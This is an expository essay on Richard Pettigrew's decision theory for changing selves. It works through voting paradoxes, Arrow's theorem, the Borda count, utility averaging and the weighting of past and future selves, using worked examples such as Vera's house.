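A vote would avoid comparing the strengths of preferences, because it uses only the order in which each self ranks the options. If Vera's self from each of the three periods has one vote, keeping the house wins 2 to 1, and nobody needs to know how her 9 compares with her 1.

Pettigrew compares the problem to cases where a group has to combine its members' judgements, such as when climate scientists combine their estimates of how far the sea will rise or citizens combine their preferences to choose a government. Here, each past, present and possible future self has a ranking of the options, and a rule combines these into one ranking for the whole person.

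### A majority that goes in circles

Majority voting works well enough with two options, apart from ties, but it can fail with three. Suppose a woman of thirty has to settle permanently in a city (A), on the coast (B) or in her home village (C), and she knows how her preferences will change.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young self | City | Coast | Village |
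| Middle-aged self | Coast | Village | City |
| Old self | Village | City | Coast |

The city beats the coast 2 to 1, because her young and old selves both prefer it. The coast beats the village 2 to 1, and the village beats the city 2 to 1. So wherever she settles, two of her three selves would prefer the same other place. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces it with the same pattern of rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB).

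She could compare two places first and then compare the winner with the third, but the result would depend on which two she compared first. She would choose the village if she started with the city and the coast, but the city if she started with the coast and the village.

### Arrow's theorem in one life

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings could do better. He listed conditions that a good rule might have to meet, and in 1951 he proved that no rule meets all of them when there are more than two options. The table gives the modern version of his conditions, with selves in place of voters.

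| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every combination of rankings the selves might have |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Unanimity (weak Pareto) | If every self prefers one option to another, so does the result |
| Non-dictatorship | No self gets its way on every pair of options whatever the others want |
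| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The result's order for two options depends only on how each self orders those two |

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to return a ranking for every possible combination of the selves' rankings. There are 13 ways to rank three options if we allow ties, so three selves could have 13³ = 2,197 combinations. Majority voting meets the last three conditions, but it returns a cycle instead of a ranking for combinations like the one above.

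A *dictator* among selves is a self $k$ whose strict preferences always prevail. In symbols, for any options $x$ and $y$, and whatever the other selves prefer,

$$x \succ_k y \;\Rightarrow\; x \succ y$$

where $\succ_k$ is the self's own preference and $\succ$ is the result. The dictator needn't be the present self. Pettigrew also mentions the self at the start of a person's thinking life, and the "best" self at the height of its powers. But the simplest form of the Present-aim Theory does make the present self a dictator. Pettigrew objects that the person could then never break free of her current values unless doing so happened to serve them. Aneri couldn't weigh how well conservation suits her now against how well the police would suit her later, because only one of those considerations would count.

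Averaging utilities can violate unanimity, even though unanimity may look like the safest condition. Unanimity also conflicts with the attractive idea that each self should decide how its own years go. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that, if any combination of preferences is allowed, unanimity is incompatible with giving each person the final say over some private matters.

Sen's problem can also arise between one person's selves. Suppose a man can take an idle year in his youth, in old age, or never. His young self despises idleness and ranks "never" first, but would rather get an idle year over with in youth than have one in old age. His old self thinks an idle year would do the most good in youth, but prefers one in old age to none. If each self decides about its own time, the young self ranks "never" above "youth", and the old self ranks "old age" above "never". Yet both selves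 prefer "youth" to "old age", which completes a cycle. Hare's requirement avoids the cycle by counting only each self's preference about its own time, but the result is an idle year in old age, which both selves think is worse than one in youth.

Someone might instead accept a less orderly result, such as a ranking in which strict preferences are transitive but ties need not be. The philosopher Allan Gibbard considered rules that guarantee rankings of this kind. If such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions except non-dictatorship, it gives every member of some group a veto. If all three of Vera's selves had vetoes, the rule would rank keeping and selling equally, so it wouldn't help her decide.

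Limiting the combinations of rankings that the rule has to handle seems more promising. Suppose Vera could also let the house to tenants. Keeping, letting and selling lie on a line from holding on to the house to giving it up. Her past and last selves might rank them in that order, and her present self in the reverse order. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting can't produce a cycle when the number of voters is odd, the options lie on a shared line, and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite point in either direction. The median voter's favourite wins, which for Vera is keeping the house.

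The three places the woman is choosing between can't be arranged on such a line. Nobody with preferences of this kind ranks the middle option last, but each of the three places is some self's last choice. Cycles may therefore be uncommon in lives that change along one dimension, such as from adventurous to quiet. They are more likely when someone's health, family and ambitions all change at once.

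### The Borda count

Pettigrew would rather give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. He thinks a self's ranking of other options can roughly indicate how strongly it prefers one option to another. If someone ranks three careers between police officer and librarian, their preference between those two is probably stronger than if they had ranked the two next to each other.

The *Borda count*, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, uses this information. With five options, each self gives five points to its first choice, four to its second, and so on down to one. The option with the highest average wins. Pettigrew applies the method to two people choosing among five careers. Call them Ines and Omar. Each has a present self and will have one of two possible future selves, with equal probability. Their rankings give the following points:

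| | Ines now | Ines later, if A | Ines later, if B | Omar now | Omar later, if A | Omar later, if B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Librarian | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Carpenter | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Actor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Park ranger | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Since we don't know which future self will exist, Pettigrew averages the present self's points with those of each possible future self, and weights the two results by their probabilities. For Ines, this gives

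$$\text{police} = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{5+4}{2} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{5+3}{2} = 4.25 \qquad \text{librarian} = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{4+5}{2} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{4+5}{2} = 4.5$$

For Omar, the police score 3.5 and the library 2.25. So Ines should prefer the library to the police and Omar should prefer the police to the library. (Carpentry also scores 3.5 for Omar, which leaves him with a tie at the top.)

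Treating Ines and Omar differently violates Independence. Both present selves prefer the police to the library, and all four possible future selves prefer the library to the police, so anyone who considers only those two careers has to treat Ines and Omar alike. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to treat them differently, because Omar's present self ranks the library last, while Ines's ranks it second.

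Critics of the Borda count usually complain that voters can manipulate it by lying about their rankings. Borda reportedly replied that he intended his scheme for honest people. A person's selves can't lie in this way, because the rule uses their actual rankings. But Ines's present self might manage to make herself dislike libraries. If she moved librarian to the bottom of her present ranking, its score would fall to 3 and the police would win, although both of her possible future selves would still prefer the library. Pettigrew doubts that people can easily change their preferences like this, and he doesn't think the possibility is a strong reason against the method.

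More seriously, the result depends on how many options Vera thinks of. If she can only keep or sell the house, keeping wins by 5 points to 4. Suppose she adds two ways of letting it, one for short stays and one for long leases, and that her past and last selves would rather sell than let, while her present self prefers selling to letting and letting to keeping. Selling now wins by 10 points to 9, although no self ranks either kind of letting first. The new options are poor evidence of how much her present self wants to sell, because Vera could keep inventing kinds of lease without making that wish any stronger.

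Pettigrew doesn't recommend the Borda count as a final answer either, because it ignores how strongly preferences are held. One person might value police work enormously and four other careers hardly at all, while another values all five enormously, with tiny differences between them. If both rank the careers in the same order, the count treats them the same. He concludes that rankings are a poor substitute for strengths of preference when those strengths can be compared, as he thinks they can between one person's selves.

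An intermediate method is to have each of Vera's selves grade the options as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. Her three selves might respectively grade keeping the house as good, terrible and acceptable, and selling it as terrible, excellent and poor. The middle grade is "acceptable" for keeping and "poor" for selling, so she keeps the house. Choosing by the middle grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, once they are adapted to allow for grades. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a result much like Arrow's returns if voters may have very different standards for awarding the same grade. Vera would therefore have to know that "terrible" means much the same to her now as it did ten years ago, which is another comparison between selves.

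### One life has only one set of rankings

Arrow's theorem is about rules that can handle every combination of rankings, but a person's selves have only one combination. The independence condition compares the results for two different combinations, so it rules nothing out here. The ban on dictators also becomes doubtful because, as Aanund Hylland pointed out, when there is only one combination, a "dictator" may just be someone who happened to be on the winning side every time.

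Someone deciding only about her own life, with full knowledge of her selves, could perhaps settle for a rule that works for their particular preferences. But philosophers who propose a rule of prudence want it to work for other people too. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder 2014) gives this reason for keeping an unrestricted domain when studying how one person combines several values. Arrow's own reason was that we look for a rule before we know what the voters prefer, and people often don't know what their future selves will prefer.

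In 1976, Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of the theorem for a single combination of rankings. These versions replace independence with *neutrality*, which requires that if the same selves are on the same sides in two disputes, the same side wins both.

Neutrality is hard to accept within a life. Suppose someone's young and old selves disagree about how she should spend her twenties and how she should spend her seventies. It would be natural to let the young self decide about her twenties and the old self about her seventies. Neutrality rules this out, because the outcome can't depend on what each dispute is about. So these versions of the theorem don't show that a reasonable rule for one life is impossible.

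The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a different objection in 1985, to applying Arrow's theorem to conflicts between a person's values. Kenneth May had applied it this way in 1954. Experimenters had found that people who compare options two at a time often have cyclical preferences, and May suggested that they were choosing whichever option was better on more criteria, as if each criterion had a vote. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause also applied the theorem to a single decision-maker in a 1986 essay.

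Hurley argued that values are unlike voters because evaluations depend on facts, a relation philosophers call *supervenience*. If we fix all the facts about two acts, we also fix which is kinder. Two voters can rank the same acts differently, and one voter can change their mind, but the ranking of those acts by kindness can't change while the facts stay the same. The unrestricted domain condition, however, requires a rule to handle every ranking of the same options that each value might produce. Hurley concluded that we shouldn't impose this condition when weighing moral values.

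This objection is weaker when the voters are one person's selves at different times, because Vera's attitude to the house can reverse without any change in the house. That is how her problem arose. The objection would be stronger if there were facts about what is worth wanting, but then Vera could look for those facts instead of holding a vote.

Binder's own theorems allow for values that rank only some of the options, and selves can be like this too. Vera's present self, for instance, has no view about her later years. Suppose that whenever only one self has a view about a pair of options, that self decides. Take two selves and four options. One self prefers $w$ to $x$ and $y$ to $z$, and has no other views. The other prefers $x$ to $y$ and $z$ to $w$. The results are

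$$w \succ x, \qquad x \succ y, \qquad y \succ z, \qquad z \succ w$$

which is a cycle, although the two selves don't disagree about a single pair. Binder is writing about the values or identities that someone has at one time, but nothing in the argument depends on that. The problem can disappear if the selves' views are sufficiently connected. Binder shows that a transitive result is possible, without any one value imposing its preferences, provided that whenever one value prefers $x$ to $y$ and another prefers $y$ to $z$, some value prefers $x$ to $z$.

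### Who gets a vote

A life has no given list of voters, so the result of a vote among a person's selves can depend on how the life is divided. Vera keeps the house by 2 votes to 1 if each period has a vote, and by 35 to 2 if each year does. The result is the same either way, but only because of where the divisions between periods happen to fall. Suppose that during her two bad years she first can't stand the repairs, then the neighbours, and finally the cost. If each phase counts as a separate self, selling wins 3 to 2.

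As with strengths, if we count equal units of time, the result no longer depends on where the divisions fall. But Vera's first twenty years then have 20 of the 37 votes, so her preferences from those years win regardless of what she wants at any other time. If we treat those years as one self, that self is a dictator in Arrow's sense. More generally, values that a person holds for more than half the time can never lose.

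One could instead start a new self whenever the person's values change. That works for Brenda's sudden conversion, but many changes are gradual, and it's hard to say exactly when someone stopped being adventurous. It would also bring back the original problem, because periods in which a person often changed her mind about small things would get more votes than settled ones.

Aneri's choice of career also affects which selves will vote. Say her present self has one vote and her selves in each of the next two decades have one each. If she joins the police, her later selves will favour policing, which wins 2 to 1. If she chooses conservation, her later selves will share her present preference for it, and it wins 3 to 0. Each career wins among the selves she would have if she chose it. Pettigrew's calculation for Ines and Omar doesn't settle this, because it takes the probability of each future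 self as given, and Aneri's choice changes those probabilities.

### Groups that can't keep to their plans

So far, each vote has been about a single decision, but people also make plans they can revise later, and combining several views fairly can make those plans unstable. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) study groups whose members share the same goods over time but differ in patience. They have in mind households, committees, and the different motives within one person.

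In their example, Constantine values a good half as much for each day of delay, and Patience values it 0.8 times as much. Each of them is perfectly consistent. They decide together by adding up their utilities. Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10:

$$10 + 10 = 20 \;>\; 15(0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5$$

If both offers are a day later, they choose to wait for the 15:

$$10(0.5 + 0.8) = 13 \;<\; 15(0.5^2 + 0.8^2) = 13.35$$

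But the next day they face the original choice again and take the 10. Constantine hardly cares about distant dates, so Patience has more influence over plans for the distant future than over what they do today. The pair therefore looks like a single person whose discount rate declines with delay.

Methods other than adding utilities also have this problem. Jackson and Yariv prove that if the members differ in patience, any collective utility function that respects unanimity and has no dictator must be time-inconsistent. They also ran a laboratory experiment in which people made decisions for groups whose members discounted at different rates. Three quarters of the people deciding showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent.

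Voting also tends to produce cycles. Jackson and Yariv (2012), in slides for *Collective Dynamic Choice*, explain that the impatient care most about getting things soon, the patient about the total amount, and the moderately patient about how it is spread over time. Because these three concerns conflict, there may be no median voter whose preference decides the outcome.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the result about inconsistency depends on a further assumption, that the group evaluates the future in the same way on every date. A group can be consistent without a dictator if its members' weights change over time. If member $i$ starts with weight $w_i$ and discounts by $\beta_i$ a day, the weight on day $\tau$ must be

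$$w_i(\tau) = \frac{w_i\,\beta_i^{\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\,\beta_j^{\tau}}$$

If Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, his weight falls to about 38 per cent after one day, which is just low enough for them to wait for the 15 as planned. After ten days, his weight is below 1 per cent.

That may seem unfair to Constantine, but Millner and Heal have an example that makes it look more reasonable. The twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune at sixty. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly. Ten years later, a planner who still gave the twins equal weight would want to give Ada some of Bertha's remaining money. A planner who judged their lives from the date of the inheritance would leave Bertha's money alone, because Ada has already had her share.

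These examples fit competing motives better than selves at different times, because Constantine and Patience are both there every day to enjoy what they chose, while a young self is gone by the time the old one benefits. But a person who regularly reconsiders how much weight to give her selves could still have the same problem. Under Millner and Heal's solution, she would fix the weights from one starting date. It isn't obvious why her later selves should accept a date that suits the self who chose it.

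### A contract among selves, or a single agent

Donald Bruckner proposes a contract between a person's selves instead of a vote. In a contract theory of justice, just principles are the ones that representatives of people with conflicting claims would agree to in a suitably described situation. Bruckner applies the same method to prudence, with representatives for a person's earlier and later selves.

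One advantage of a contract is that the parties can trade. Suppose Vera could sell the house with a right to buy it back in two years. Her present and last selves might both accept that, but it wouldn't be an option in a vote between keeping and selling. What the representatives agree to, though, depends on what we allow them to know and how much risk they will take. Cautious representatives who don't know which self they speak for might insist on sparing Vera the two bad years, while others might multiply the strength of each preference by the number of years it lasts. If the point of a contract is mutual benefit, it is also hard to explain why her past self should have a representative, since that self can no longer enjoy anything it bargains for.

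Christine Korsgaard's reply to Parfit raises a doubt about both votes and contracts. She argues that a person is a single agent for practical reasons, whatever the truth about personal identity. A person has only one body, so she must settle the conflicts among her desires to act at all. Much of what she does today also makes sense only as part of a project that takes years, such as raising a child or learning a profession. In pursuing it, she already treats the future as her own, which gives her a unity that a mere set of time-slices lacks.

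Brian Hedden defends a view much closer to the one Korsgaard attacked. He thinks that what a person should rationally do at a given time depends only on her mental states at that time, and that her past and future selves have no special authority over her merely because they are hers.

Hedden's view gives voting less support than one might expect. If Vera's other selves are in this respect like other people, it's unclear why a majority of them should be able to tell her what to do with her house. But if Korsgaard is right, the past wish was Vera's own, and she can ask whether her reasons for it were good instead of just counting it. To justify voting, the selves must be separate enough to have a vote each, but closely enough related for the result to bind them all. Pettigrew tries to meet both conditions by treating the person as a kind of corporate body.

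Korsgaard's argument is still compatible with some uses of a voting rule, because it explains why Vera has to reach one decision about the house, but not which one.

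## Averaging the utilities of past, present and future selves

Pettigrew recommends averaging the selves' utilities instead of holding a vote, and calls this the *Aggregate Utility Solution*. The present self decides for all the others, like the chief executive of a company.

The present self should use its own beliefs, which should already take account of the other selves' beliefs. Pettigrew adds that no other self could complain about this, because all of them want an accurate picture of the world. They could complain if the present self used only its own utilities, because the selves don't all want the same things.

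The person should choose the act $a$ for which this value is highest:

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \,\|\, a) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(a \,\&\, w_s)$$

- $s$ is a state, which specifies how the world might be and what utilities the person would have at each time. The first of these parts is the possible world $w_s$.
- $P(s \,\|\, a)$ is how likely the present self thinks $s$ is if the person does $a$.
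- $U_{s,i}(a \,\&\, w_s)$ is the utility that the self at time $t_i$ in state $s$ gives to doing $a$ in that world.
- $\alpha_{s,i}$ is the weight of that self. Weights lie between 0 and 1, and in each state they add up to 1.

The person first averages her selves' utilities within each state, then multiplies each average by the probability of the state and adds up the results. If she is certain what will happen and gives every self the same weight, this method is close to Bricker's averaged ranking of lives. Like Bricker's, it requires utilities on a common scale. It also assumes that every state contains the same number of selves, so it would have to be extended to cover choices about how long to live.

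### Averaging before or after computing expected value

One could instead calculate each self's expected utility for an act and then average the results. Pettigrew uses a couple's choice of restaurant to show that the order of these steps matters. Isaak and Jeremy can go to Silvio's or Thai Garden. Either Silvio's is serving baked ziti and Thai Garden chicken curry, or Silvio's is serving meatballs and Thai Garden vegetable curry. The couple disagree about which is more likely.

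| | Isaak | Jeremy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ziti and chicken curry | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Utility of Silvio's with ziti | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Utility of Silvio's with meatballs | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Utility of Thai Garden with chicken curry | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Utility of Thai Garden with vegetable curry | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Expected value of Silvio's** | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| **Expected value of Thai Garden** | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

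The last column shows the expected values computed from the couple's averaged probabilities and averaged utilities. Thai Garden scores 4 and Silvio's 2.5, although Isaak and Jeremy both prefer Silvio's. Averaging their individual expected values instead would preserve their shared preference, giving Silvio's 2.9 and Thai Garden 2.4.

Pettigrew thinks Isaak and Jeremy's agreement is superficial, because they prefer the same restaurant for different reasons. Isaak would love the chicken curry but doubts that it is on the menu. Jeremy is confident that it is on the menu but isn't very excited about it. Pettigrew thinks we should combine people's reasons before we combine their conclusions.

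He supports this with a case about ten miners trapped together in one of two flooding shafts. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Kai is certain the miners are in shaft A, and Leo is certain they are in shaft B, so both think blocking one shaft would be better than blocking neither. But if we give their beliefs equal weight, blocking either shaft saves five miners on average, so the rescuers should block neither. This comparison is only partly convincing, because Kai and Leo don't agree on an action, whereas Isaak and Jeremy both want to go to Silvio's.

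Pettigrew's position is easier to accept when the two diners are selves of one person. Suppose Isaak is a man's past self and Jeremy is his present self, who has since learned more about the menus. Pettigrew's formula uses only the present self's probabilities, which put the chance of chicken curry at 90 per cent. With these probabilities, the past self's utilities give Thai Garden an expected value of 9.1 and Silvio's 2.9. Averaging these with the present self's expected values puts Thai Garden ahead by 6 to 3.3, even though both selves preferred Silvio's. The past self preferred it only because he was badly informed about the curry.

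Averaging utilities before or after computing expected value gives the same result if the weights are the same in every state and we use the present self's beliefs throughout. The order matters if computing expected values first would let another self's mistaken or outdated beliefs affect the result.

### How finely to describe the outcomes

If we average utilities first, the recommendation can change when we describe the same outcomes in more detail. The philosopher Matthias Hild identified this problem in 2001.

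In Pettigrew's illustration, Maura and Noni can stay at home, which they both value at 0, or see a film called *Washington*. It is either a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura values the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni has the opposite tastes. Each is 75 per cent confident that it is the film she would like. Seeing it therefore has the same expected value for both:

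$$0.75 \times 3 + 0.25 \times (-5) = 1$$

If we describe the outcome simply as "seeing *Washington*", the average utility is 1 and they should go. If we distinguish the two possible films, the average utility of each is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so they should stay at home. Hild showed that the preference can keep switching forever as the descriptions become more detailed.

The same thing can happen within one life. Let Maura be a woman's past self and Noni her present self, who has seen a review suggesting that the film is the drama. The short description is misleading because the past self's utility of 1 for "seeing *Washington*" depends on a belief the woman no longer holds. Combined with her present beliefs, the past self's utilities give the film an expected value of −3. The average of −3 and the present self's 1 is −1, which matches the more detailed calculation.

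Pettigrew answers that each state must specify everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Further detail then changes nobody's utilities, so it can't change the recommendation. For example, if all of a person's selves cared only about their own pleasure and pain, a state wouldn't have to specify the number of stars. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends her own theory of choice under risk in a similar way.

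This seems right, but it makes the calculation harder. "Selling the house" would be too coarse a description for Vera if her past self cared whether a buyer would demolish it. She would have to distinguish a sale to a developer from a sale to a family, even if the difference no longer matters to her. The answer also assumes that the number of relevant details is finite.

How often the problem arises within one life is less clear. In his 2018 draft, Pettigrew imagines adopting a child, Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and expects his values to shift as he learns more about her. He calculates that adoption is worth 2 if the description leaves out her temperament and 0 if it includes it, compared with 1 for not adopting. But the figure of 0 depends on a one-in-three chance that he will become certain of the wrong temperament. That can't happen in his example, because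 he updates his beliefs correctly on the evidence. With the probabilities corrected, adoption is worth 2 on both descriptions. Future changes of mind that follow the evidence therefore needn't cause Hild's problem, though outdated beliefs can.

### Why take an average

Instead of averaging numbers, we could take the middle one or multiply them together. Pettigrew's argument for averages starts from what he calls the *principle of minimal mutilation*, that a compromise between several sets of attitudes shouldn't be further from them than it needs to be.

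Suppose three people value going to the cinema and playing darts at (3, 6), (8, 9) and (6, 3), and someone proposes (6, 1) as a compromise. This can't be right, because (6, 4) is closer to all three. On a graph, the three people's utilities form the corners of a triangle, and their weighted averages are exactly the points inside it or on its edges. Bruno de Finetti proved that for any point outside the triangle, some other point is closer to every corner. Moving away from a point in the triangle always takes us further from at least one corner. The same holds for any number of people and outcomes, so only weighted averages satisfy the principle that no alternative should be closer to everyone.

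The theorem uses straight-line distance, and the argument depends on this choice. Take two selves with utilities (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we measure distance by adding up the differences in utility, the compromise (0, 1) is at a distance of 1 from each self and no point is closer to both, although (0, 1) isn't a weighted average of them. Pettigrew excludes this measure by setting out five conditions that a measure of distance should meet. One is that if we swap a person's utilities for two outcomes, so that she now ranks them in the opposite order from someone else, the distance between the two people should increase by an amount that depends only on how large the gaps between their utilities are. It is hard to have a firm opinion about this condition, but without it the argument would allow compromises that aren't weighted averages.

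Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't settle whether Vera should keep the house or sell it. Her decision depends only on the weighted average of how much more each self values keeping the house than selling it. These differences are +2 for her past self, −9 for her present self and +1 for her later self. Their weighted average can be any number from −9 to +2, so the weights determine which option she should choose.

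### Vera's weights

If each of the three periods has the same weight, selling wins:

$$\frac{2 - 9 + 1}{3} = -2$$

If each year has the same weight, keeping wins:

$$\frac{(20 \times 2) - (2 \times 9) + (15 \times 1)}{37} = \frac{40 - 18 + 15}{37} = +1$$

Suppose she gives her past self no weight and her present self a weight of $w$, which leaves $1 - w$ for her later self. The value of keeping minus the value of selling is then $-9w + (1 - w) = 1 - 10w$, so she should sell if $w$ is more than 0.1.

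Counting her past self makes selling slightly harder to justify. If her past self had all the weight not given to her present self, she should sell if $w$ was more than 2/11, or about 0.18. So she should sell if her present self has more than about 18 per cent of the total weight, and keep the house if it has less than 10 per cent. She needs to decide how to divide the rest between her past and later selves only if the figure is in between.

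Eighteen per cent is a large share for the self who is making the decision, because her present period lasts only 2 of the 37 years, or about 5 per cent. If she weights her life by years and treats all the other years alike, she should sell only if each of the present two years counts slightly more than three times as much as any other.

### Giving more weight to closely connected selves

A natural reason to favour the present comes from Parfit's idea that people may care less about later selves who have less in common with them. Pettigrew accepts this idea and uses it to set the weights. He shares more memories, beliefs, hopes and fears with the person he will be next month than with the one he will be in thirty years. He would rather his closest friend rode her favourite roller-coaster than a stranger rode theirs, and he thinks he may favour his nearer selves for the same sort of reason.

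The chance of dying before the later date could explain only a little of this favouritism. If someone would rather have one block of chocolate today than two in a week, and enjoys each block equally, their risk of dying within the week would have to be about 50 per cent to explain the choice.

What Vera does can depend on how fast the connection fades. Suppose a year's weight falls by 10 per cent for each year between it and now, whether it is in the past or the future. Keeping then scores about 22.2 and selling about 17.1. If the weight falls by 20 per cent a year, selling scores about 16.2 and keeping about 11. To choose between these rates, Vera would have to know how much she has in common with herself at other ages, and it isn't obvious how anyone could measure that accurately enough.

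In 2018 the philosopher Arif Ahmed objected to Parfit's view, arguing that psychological connections don't fade at a steady rate. Within an hour, a person forgets most of what she is doing now, but her character and important memories may last for decades. She therefore shares much less with herself in an hour than with herself in a minute, but almost as much with herself in a year and an hour as with herself in a year and a minute. If her concern for her future selves follows these connections, her discount rate will decline with delay, and she may reverse her plans as the dates approach. Someone could exploit those reversals, so Ahmed concludes that such discounting is irrational. Pettigrew accepts that she could be exploited but denies that this makes her irrational.

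Ahmed also thinks that a rational person's discount for a given delay can't depend on today's date. Pettigrew replies that it can if the days are different. Someone may remember little of an ordinary Friday in March by the following morning, but a great deal of the day her first child was born. She would then be more closely connected to the next day's self on the day of the birth than on the Friday, and could reasonably care about that self more.

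Another worry is that having little in common with someone is not much of an excuse for harming them. People may do more for friends than for strangers, but they may not inflict a serious loss on a stranger to give a friend a small treat. In Pettigrew's own case of the captives, whoever is in charge should consider what the others want, which suggests that power over other selves also matters. Vera has complete power over what happens to the house during her last fifteen years, however little she has in common with the person she will be then.

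Averaging can also undo the selves' impatience. Suppose a person has a self on each of three days, and each self halves the value of chocolate for every day it has to wait. Whether averaging undoes this impatience depends on how the later selves value chocolate that the person has already eaten. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), which analyses one person's saving and spending as a conflict between selves, assumes as a benchmark that each self is indifferent to past consumption. Pettigrew's model of discounting gives past goods their full value. The table shows the total value of one block of chocolate to all three selves.

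| | Eaten on day 1 | Eaten on day 2 | Eaten on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selves indifferent to the past | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Selves who value past goods fully | 3 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

With equal weights, the person in the first row should save her chocolate for the last day, although on each day she would rather eat it at once than wait. The person in the second row should eat it immediately. The difference is hard to detect from what people do. Nobody can affect their own past, so choices only partly reveal preferences about it, as the 2026 paper points out. The paper adds that the selves would fully agree only if the person valued past consumption more than present consumption, and valued it more the longer ago it was.

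### Giving more weight to selves with similar values

Pettigrew thinks shared values are another kind of connection between selves. He applies this to Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity but will later wish he hadn't. If Fernando discounted his retired self only because it was distant in time, a strong enough later wish to keep the money would still outweigh his present generosity. Pettigrew finds that implausible. If weight also depends on similarity of values, the retired self gets less weight the further its values are from Fernando's present ones. The comparison covers only outcomes that are possible in the decision at hand, so disagreement about some fantastic scenario doesn't matter.

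This protects Fernando's donation from any later wish, however strong, only if the weight falls quickly enough as the wish gets stronger. If doubling a wish's strength reduces its weight by only a third, the stronger wish still counts for more overall, and a strong enough wish will win. A steeper fall would prevent this, but then the retired self would have less influence the more the money mattered to it. That may seem reasonable if Fernando's later self is merely greedy, but much less so if he will have come to care desperately about something worthwhile that he can't yet appreciate.

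Weighting Vera's past and later selves by how similar their values are to her present ones would favour selling the house, because both selves disagree with her about it and would get less weight. She might reasonably distrust a rule that gives them less weight for disagreeing, since she was trying to settle that disagreement.

### Whether any weights are required

Pettigrew doesn't claim that rationality requires any of these weightings. A person may consider how much she has in common with her other selves and what they gave up for her, but she can usually choose different weights without being irrational. The few firm limits he finds are closer to moral requirements, such as the duty to give some weight to past selves who made sacrifices.

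Pettigrew also rejects a requirement to weight all selves equally. Someone who had to give her self fifty years away the same weight as her present self might feel that her decisions were no longer her own. The philosopher Peter Railton described a similar alienation in people who try to live by a utilitarian morality that gives no special place to their own concerns. Pettigrew thinks this worry is more serious for a theory of rational choice, because morality may have to take people beyond their own point of view, but he sees no reason why decision theory should. Equal weights are still permissible for anyone who doesn't feel alienated by them.

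A person's wishes about her own values might help her choose. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. Pettigrew rejects a theory on which these *higher-order* wishes alone settle the choice, because they could then override everything else a person values. David Strohmaier (2021) suggests in his review that they deserve more than the three pages the book gives them, especially as they reappear in a later chapter. Giang's wish looks like a good reason to give extra weight to a less serious future self.

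But using such wishes to set the weights makes it harder to keep the weights separate from the utilities. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) raises this problem with the example of Bob, who could become a happy conspiracy theorist. The paper suggests that Bob's present utilities would already include how much he wants that future self to count. If so, giving the conspiracy theorist a separate weight could count the same attitude twice. Pettigrew's distinction between local and decision-making values avoids this double counting only if a person can say what she values now without already deciding how much her other selves matter.

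Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, admires the book but argues that leaving the weights open limits its practical use. Pettigrew wanted a theory that people could use to deliberate. But the part about rationality doesn't settle whether Fernando should bind himself, because it requires little more of his weights than that they add up to 1. Once he has decided, he can check that some set of weights would support his choice, but Burri finds this a disappointingly small role for the theory.

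Burri is also dissatisfied with the further advice about connection. She imagines Fernanda, who would like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give the money to charity. If Fernanda favours the self whose values are closest to her present ones, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her retired self because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this, since Pettigrew doesn't claim to list every consideration that bears on the weights. But if people can always add further considerations, the theory offers only some useful pointers. Burri doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

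The criticism is fair when there are only two options and the selves disagree about them, as in Vera's case. With more options, the theory can rule some out whatever weights the selves are given. Suppose Vera's past, present and later selves value keeping the house at 2, 0 and 1, selling it at 0, 9 and 0, and letting it to tenants at 0.5, 1 and 0.25. No set of weights makes letting the best option, so on Pettigrew's theory she shouldn't let the house, even though letting is every self's second choice and might look like a sensible compromise.

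## When the choice decides which preferences one will have

Unlike Vera's, Aneri's later selves depend on which career she chooses. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) asked what a prudent person should do when a choice will shape the preferences they later use to judge it.

He uses two examples. In one, you are a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and you will come to prefer whichever life you choose. In the other, you are thinking of getting married. If you marry, you will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that yours falls short of them, and wish you were single. If you stay single, you will have less exacting standards and wish you had married. Hare and Hedden, in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, supply names for the two kinds of decision: the career choice is self-reinforcing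 and the marriage choice is self-frustrating. (This is Caspar Hare, not R. M. Hare.)

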